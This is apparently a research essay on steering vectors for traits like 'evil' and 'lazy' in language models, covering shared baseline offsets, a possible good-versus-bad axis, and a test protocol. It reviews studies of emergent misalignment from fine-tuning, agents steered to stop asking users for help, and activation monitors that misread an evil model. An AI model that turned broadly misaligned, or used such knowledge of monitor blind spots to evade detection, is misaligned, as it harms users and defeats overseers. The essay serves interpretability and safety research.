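Steering results are irrelevant to comparisons between vectors, because an offset can be essential for steering and still make "evil" and "lazy" look related when they are not.

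For monitoring, keeping the offset in the vector can hide the difference between an evil model and a harmless character. Suppose that the offset and the trait-specific parts all have a squared length of 4 and are at right angles to one another. A monitor subtracts the default mean from the model's current activation and takes the dot product with a chosen vector:

| What the model is doing | Whole "evil" vector | "Evil"-specific part | Shared offset |
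|---|---|---|---|
| Answering normally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Playing a cheerful character | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Playing an evil character | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Being evil without playing a character | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The whole vector gives the same reading for a model playing a cheerful character as for one that has turned evil without playing a character. Reading the shared part and the remainder separately distinguishes all four combinations of evil or not and playing a character or not. Real activations won't separate this neatly, and further training may make a model evil in a different way than a prompt does, so the monitor would need testing on both kinds of model.

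A low reading can also be misleading. Ha and colleagues found that telling a model to be a cynical person lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.39 to 0.74 across the three models they tested, while the cosine between its activations and the reactions vector changed by at most 0.055. All three empathy vectors together captured only about 3% of the squared length of the average shift that persona prompts caused in the activations, so a monitor based on these vectors would have missed most of the change.

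There is no good reason to remove the offset by default when steering. If the researcher wants to steer a model toward evil without the other effects of playing a character, she can try keeping all, half or none of the offset, choose the best version on one set of questions, and test it on another. The best fraction may differ between traits, as it did for anger and surprise.

She should also include questions where the trait shouldn't show. Blank and colleagues found that strong steering towards an animal made models name it even when asked for their least favourite animal. In their tests on Llama and OLMo, another open model, they therefore considered only settings where this happened less than 10% of the time. For "evil", she could ask the model who it is, or have it write dialogue for a kind character. If the model claims a new identity or makes the kind character cruel, the vector has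 effects she didn't want, even if its score for evil is high.

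## Telling an offset from a real good-versus-bad axis

If steering towards evil also makes a model lazy, the model may represent its good and bad traits along a single axis, with kindness and diligence at one end and cruelty and laziness at the other. High cosines between the vectors for different vices could come from such an axis or from a baseline that the vectors share. If they come from the baseline, vectors for hobbies would have high cosines too. Both could affect the same vectors, so it is useful to estimate how much each contributes.

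There is some behavioural evidence for a single axis. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours related to alignment. One component explained 60.2% of the variance, the next explained 7.8%, and 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. But these correlations are across models, and they could arise because careful developers improve every behaviour at once, even if each model represents the behaviours separately. Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out whether it has such an axis.

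### A model with both an offset and an axis

Suppose each trait vector has three parts:

v_i = s + a_i g + t_i

As before, s is the shared offset and t_i is the trait-specific part. The new vector g is the good-versus-bad axis. (It has nothing to do with the global mean, which had the same letter earlier and cancels in the subtraction.) The number a_i is +1 for a good trait and −1 for a bad one. If all the parts are at right angles, two different traits have the dot product

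v_i · v_j = |s|² + a_i a_j |g|²

If |s|² = 4, |g|² = 3 and |t|² = 3, every vector has a squared length of 10. Two traits of the same valence then have a cosine of (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7, and a good and a bad trait have a cosine of (4 − 3)/10 = 0.1. Centring a large set with equal numbers of good and bad traits removes s but not g, because +g and −g cancel in the average being subtracted. The squared length falls to 6, and the cosines become 0.5 and −0.5.

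| What the vectors contain | Same valence, raw | Good and bad, raw | Same valence, centred | Good and bad, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset only | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Axis only | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The sign of the similarity between trait vectors can distinguish an offset from an axis. An offset alone makes the similarity positive for every pair, including good–bad pairs, whereas an axis alone makes it negative for good–bad pairs. The test should use good–bad pairs that aren't direct opposites, such as "kind" and "lazy", because "kind" and "cruel" could point in opposite directions without any general axis.

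If the raw cosines between good and bad vectors are clearly negative across many unrelated pairs, the offset alone can't explain them. Positive cosines are less informative, because there may still be a good-versus-bad axis that is shorter than the offset, as in the last row of the table.

Using the default prompt as the baseline makes the sign test less sensitive, because a chat model's default character is already good. Suppose the baseline sits at +1 on the axis. Subtracting it leaves the good traits with no g component and the bad ones with −2g. In the example, the cosine is then 0.84 between two bad traits, 0.57 between two good ones, and 0.35 between a good and a bad one. Even with no other offset, the good–bad cosine would be 0 rather than negative.

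A more robust measure uses dot products. Average them over pairs of good traits, over pairs of bad traits, and over mixed pairs, then calculate

gap = (good pairs + bad pairs)/2 − mixed pairs

In the example this is (7 + 7)/2 − 1 = 6, which is 2|g|². With the default at +1, the three averages are 4, 16 and 4, and the gap is still 6. The gap doesn't change because a new baseline adds the same vector d to every trait vector. This adds 2G·d + |d|² to the average for good pairs, 2B·d + |d|² for bad pairs and (G + B)·d + |d|² for mixed pairs, where G and B are the average good and bad vectors. These terms cancel exactly in the gap, and so does any sampling error in the baseline.

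Dot products alone can't separate an offset from a real similarity, but the labels "good" and "bad" add information that the vectors lack. However, the gap measures any difference between the two groups, including a difference in the size of the offset. If the model plays bad characters more strongly than good ones, the offset could have a squared length of 9 in the bad vectors and 1 in the good ones. The within-group dot products would then average (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the between-group ones would be 3, giving a gap of 2 without any good-versus-bad axis.

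### How centring can delete the axis

Suppose the list contains fifty vices and no virtues. Every vector is s − g + t_i, and their average is close to s − g. Centring removes both s and g and leaves only the t_i, so the cosines fall from 0.7 to about zero.

The procedure has deleted the axis the researcher wanted to test, so she might wrongly conclude from this drop that the similarity was an artefact of the baseline. An offset with a squared length of 7 and no axis would have given her the same numbers before and after. This is a practical risk with the lists of faults common in safety research.

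Adding a few good traits to the list doesn't fully solve the problem. The table shows the cosines after centring for large sets with different proportions of bad traits.

| Share of bad traits | Two bad traits | Two good traits | A good and a bad trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | – | – |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.72 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

If 80% of the traits are bad, the average vector is closer to the bad end of the axis. Centring therefore removes most of the component along that axis from the bad vectors and increases it in the good ones. The vices then look almost unrelated and the virtues look like a tight cluster, although the model represents them symmetrically.

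If the list can't be balanced, the researcher can average the good traits and the bad traits separately and subtract the midpoint of the two averages. In this model, the midpoint is s plus a little trait-specific content, whatever the ratio of good to bad traits. With only two or three good traits, the trait-specific content may be substantial.

### A test protocol

A researcher who wants to know whether "evil" and "lazy" share more than a baseline could proceed as follows.

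1. **Balance the traits.** Choose about ten good and ten bad traits that cover morals, competence and mood, and add a few neutral ones, such as formal and casual. Ask several people to label them before looking at any vectors, since opinions may differ on a trait like "outgoing". Then compute the gap and compare it with the gaps from shuffled labels. Three good and three bad traits allow only ten distinct splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, whereas ten of each allow 92,378.

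2. **Add two kinds of placebo.** The coffee lover and the stamp collector should fall midway between the good and bad traits. In the worked example, their dot product with any trait is 4, compared with 7 and 1 for the trait pairs. The second kind separates badness from distance from the assistant, by pairing each with its usual opposite. A saintly ghost is good but unlike an assistant, while a courteous consultant who falsifies figures is bad but sounds like one. If the ghost lands at the "bad" end, the axis is mostly about playing a character.

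3. **Use two baselines.** Compute the raw cosines against the default prompt and again against an average of several placebos. If the good–bad cosines are positive with the default and negative with the placebos, the offset was hiding an axis. The gap in dot products should be identical, so any change in it means there is a mistake in the code.

4. **Build two-sided contrasts.** Subtract each bad trait from its opposite, so that every vector points towards the good end. The offset largely cancels, but each vector keeps 2g if the axis exists. Positive cosines between unrelated contrasts now count in favour of an axis, especially if neutral contrasts such as formal minus casual don't share them.

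5. **Steer with the supposed axis alone.** Average the good vectors and the bad vectors from half of the traits, subtract one average from the other, and add the result under the default prompt. Then score the model on the other half of the traits. A real axis should make several unrelated faults more common in one direction and less common in the other. The shared offset, added at the same length, should change the model's voice or claimed identity without making it generally worse. A random vector of that length shows how much is mere disruption.

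The steering step is the most important because good and bad text may differ in tone or vocabulary, and such a difference could pass all the geometric tests while having little to do with how the model behaves.

### A single calm baseline

*Under Pressure* (2026) is a good test case because its vectors share a baseline. It compares seven emotional framings of a prompt with one calm version in a small language model. The most similar pair, approval and urgency, had a cosine of 0.957. Curiosity and urgency had a cosine of −0.252, and a shared offset alone can't produce a negative value.

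The main component explained 59.5% of the variance and had an absolute cosine of 0.951 with a hand-labelled direction from positive framings (curiosity and encouragement) to negative ones (pressure, threat and shame). This match is weaker evidence of a good-versus-bad axis than the cosine suggests, because the same five vectors went into both calculations. With only seven vectors in all, two loose clusters would be enough to produce a close match. Approval was also nearly identical to urgency, which is odd because approval sounds pleasant. The axis may be about pressure to perform rather than good and bad feelings.

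Hollowell's emotion vectors are better evidence for a valence axis, though only for emotions. They came from 171 emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant, so centring would not have removed a valence axis. The model had no assistant training, yet for the 45 emotions with published human ratings, the first component correlated at 0.72 with how pleasant people find each emotion. But an axis that separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, such as joy from grief, may not separate virtues from vices, such as honesty from deceit.

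### Why the mean cosine can mislead

*Persona Non Grata* reports a mean cosine of about 0.09 between its Big Five personality vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, with a range from −0.387 to 0.468, and describes the traits as weakly correlated. Each vector points from the low end of its trait to the high end, so the neuroticism vector points from calm to anxious. The other four (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness) arguably point from less to more desirable.

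Reversing the neuroticism vector, so that all five point towards the desirable end, changes the picture:

| Model | Mean cosine as reported | Mean after reversing neuroticism | Positive pairs after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.38 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.15 | 0.47 | 10 of 10 |

The only exception is −0.007. Each trait had its own low-end sentences as a baseline, so a common default can't explain the pattern. We would expect this pattern if the vectors shared a good-versus-bad component. But five traits is a very small sample, and the four models are not four independent tests if they all used the same sentence pairs. The writers of those sentences may have made the desirable end sound more positive for every trait.

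The vectors also fit poorly with a good-versus-bad axis that includes safety. On Llama, all five desirable ends pointed slightly away from the direction for refusing harmful requests. The largest average cosine was −0.16, for conscientiousness. The signs were the same on Qwen3.5-9B. If refusing such requests belonged at the good end of the axis, these cosines should be positive.

Arbitrary signs are an even bigger issue in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, which has vectors for 385 pairs of opposites, such as joyful and miserable. Their average is 6.8% as long as a typical vector, compared with about 5% for unrelated vectors, and their mean cosine is 0.003, so they have practically no shared offset. But the order of the poles was arbitrary, and reversing a pair flips the sign of its cosine with every other vector. If about half the pairs run from good to bad and the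 rest run the other way, even a strong valence axis would give a mean cosine near zero.

### Two kinds of good

When the mean is this small, principal components don't depend on the order of the poles, so they are a better guide to those 385 pairs. The first component explains 37% of the variance and separates pairs such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy. The second explains 22% and separates pairs such as warm–cold, kind–cruel and forgiving–vengeful. In 1968, psychologists found the same two dimensions in people's judgements and described them as intellectual and social good–bad axes.

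On this evidence, the model represents laziness and cruelty as bad in largely different ways. A direction halfway between the two components would have a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a monitor that used it could respond to both faults even if the model doesn't treat them as the same thing.

The method probably had opposing effects on valence. The instructions for writing the test scenarios excluded any where one response would be more ethical or competent, which should have weakened both components. But the prompts named well-known characters along with the trait, as in "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". The researchers chose the characters that people rated highest and lowest on each trait. A character whom people rate as very cruel probably has other vices too, and the model may have imitated those as well.

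Adding characters to the prompts helped the model produce enough usable answers. When the prompt named only the trait, the model produced too few for the harmful pole of 18 of the 54 morally loaded pairs. With characters, none of the 54 failed. On 220 pairs where both methods worked, the match between the model's trait similarities and people's was 0.635 with the trait alone and 0.775 with characters. So the characters strengthened the human-like structure, but most of it was present without them.

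### Good, or merely like an assistant

*PERSONA* reports some strong cosines, although its vectors don't share a baseline either. Each compares prompts that elicit a trait with prompts that suppress it.

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |

The first three values fit a good-versus-bad axis, but they amount to little more than one finding, because the vectors for opposite traits point in nearly opposite directions. If "calm" resembles "dependable", then almost automatically "calm" will be unlike "careless" and "nervous" will resemble "careless".

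"Outgoing" and "careless" are harder to fit on a good-versus-bad axis, because being outgoing would have to count as a fault. A stereotype could explain that pair, but an axis of assistant-likeness would explain all four cosines, since a typical assistant is calm and dependable, and not especially nervous, careless or outgoing. Lu and colleagues similarly interpret the main direction among their characters as distance from the assistant.

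The steering results give further reason to doubt a single axis. Adding the "nervous" vector at the highest strength raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points out of 100 and the carelessness score by 15.4, which is far less spillover than one might expect from a cosine of 0.6. At a lower strength, steering towards carelessness raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 25.3% to 29.1%, while steering towards nervousness lowered it to 21.1%. These differences are small, so the evidence is tentative, but two vectors at the bad end of one axis should not have opposite effects on safety.

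### One behaviour from unrelated vectors

Steering vectors with low cosine similarity can still have a common effect on behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained linear probes on sparse autoencoder features for five traits of AI agents (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference) and converted the probes into steering vectors. The largest cosine between any two vectors was 0.086, yet all five made the model less likely to ask the user for help. Yap concludes that several directions in the activations can influence a single "agency axis" in behaviour.

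The cosines are weak evidence that the vectors point in separate directions, because most of the vectors came from different layers. Only two, for tool use and risk calibration, came from the same layer, and their cosine was −0.065.

The behavioural axis may also be partly an artefact. The autonomy score counted any run in which the model didn't ask the user anything, even if it did nothing at all. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration raised this score the most (by 1.29 standard deviations), but Yap found that they mainly suppressed activity. Even the deference vector made the model defer less.

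The actions that Yap counted separately provide better support. The autonomy vector raised tool calls other than questions to the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario, so the model was not simply failing to respond. A random vector of the same size would help show how much of the common effect comes from disrupting the model's habit of asking. In any case, acting independently is neither good nor bad in itself, so this is not the good-versus-bad axis.

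### Models fine-tuned into misalignment

Researchers can also study the supposed axis without character prompts, by fine-tuning a model until it becomes broadly misaligned. The original model is then a natural baseline. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) runs both models on identical prompts and averages the difference between their activations. If researchers do this for several models fine-tuned from the same original, every vector includes the changes that fine-tuning causes whether or not the training data is harmful.

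*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) avoids the untuned baseline by contrasting misaligned and aligned answers to the same 50 prompts within each fine-tuned model. According to the paper, the result may still reflect the answers' content or style. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instead compares misaligned models with controls fine-tuned on aligned data from the same three domains. The controls rarely gave misaligned answers, while the misaligned models gave them 17% to 35% of the time. Features for manipulation and sarcasm became more active in the misaligned models, but so did features for roleplay in which the model departs from the assistant role. Misaligned models therefore seem to move away from the assistant role even when no prompt assigns them a character.

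*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most thorough test, on Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning the model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports shifted its activations in nearly the same direction each time. The similarity between these shifts was 0.90 after a common component was removed, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. But random changes are a weak control, because they don't teach a model to give advice. Models trained on good advice would have been a better comparison.

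Nadaf also found that training on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, while training on harmless data raised it by 115.2. By this measure, about 90% of the apparent effect of bad data also occurred with harmless data. The difference was much clearer in ratings of the models' actual answers, with 26.9% misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data.

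Nadaf also tried something close to the last step of the protocol. The original model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. This two-sided contrast gave four main directions for each of four domains, and these directions overlapped across domains far more than expected by chance. The overlap is weak evidence by itself, because contrasts between writing styles overlapped even more. However, only 18% of the shared recklessness component lay within the shared style component.

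Adding the recklessness component to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as its strength increased, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. Blocking the component throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%; misalignment was 27.5% when a random component was blocked instead.

This is the strongest evidence here that something more than a baseline offset connects different kinds of bad behaviour. The recklessness component overlapped with the Assistant Axis (average cosine 0.565), but when Nadaf removed that overlap and repeated the blocking experiment, misalignment still fell to 0%.

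This result is not yet evidence for a single good-versus-bad axis. The component has several dimensions and comes from recklessness alone, so the result doesn't show where laziness, cruelty or kindness would lie. Blocking the component also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the blocking may have removed the model's ability to play any bad adviser.

A direct test would be to fine-tune two models in each domain, one on good advice and one on bad, and subtract the good model's activations from the bad model's. The untuned model's activations and the general effects of learning to give advice would then cancel. If the resulting vectors for medicine and finance still had a high cosine similarity, and adding their average to the untuned model made it cruel, lazy and dishonest as well as reckless, a common good-versus-bad axis would be a much better explanation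 than a shared offset.
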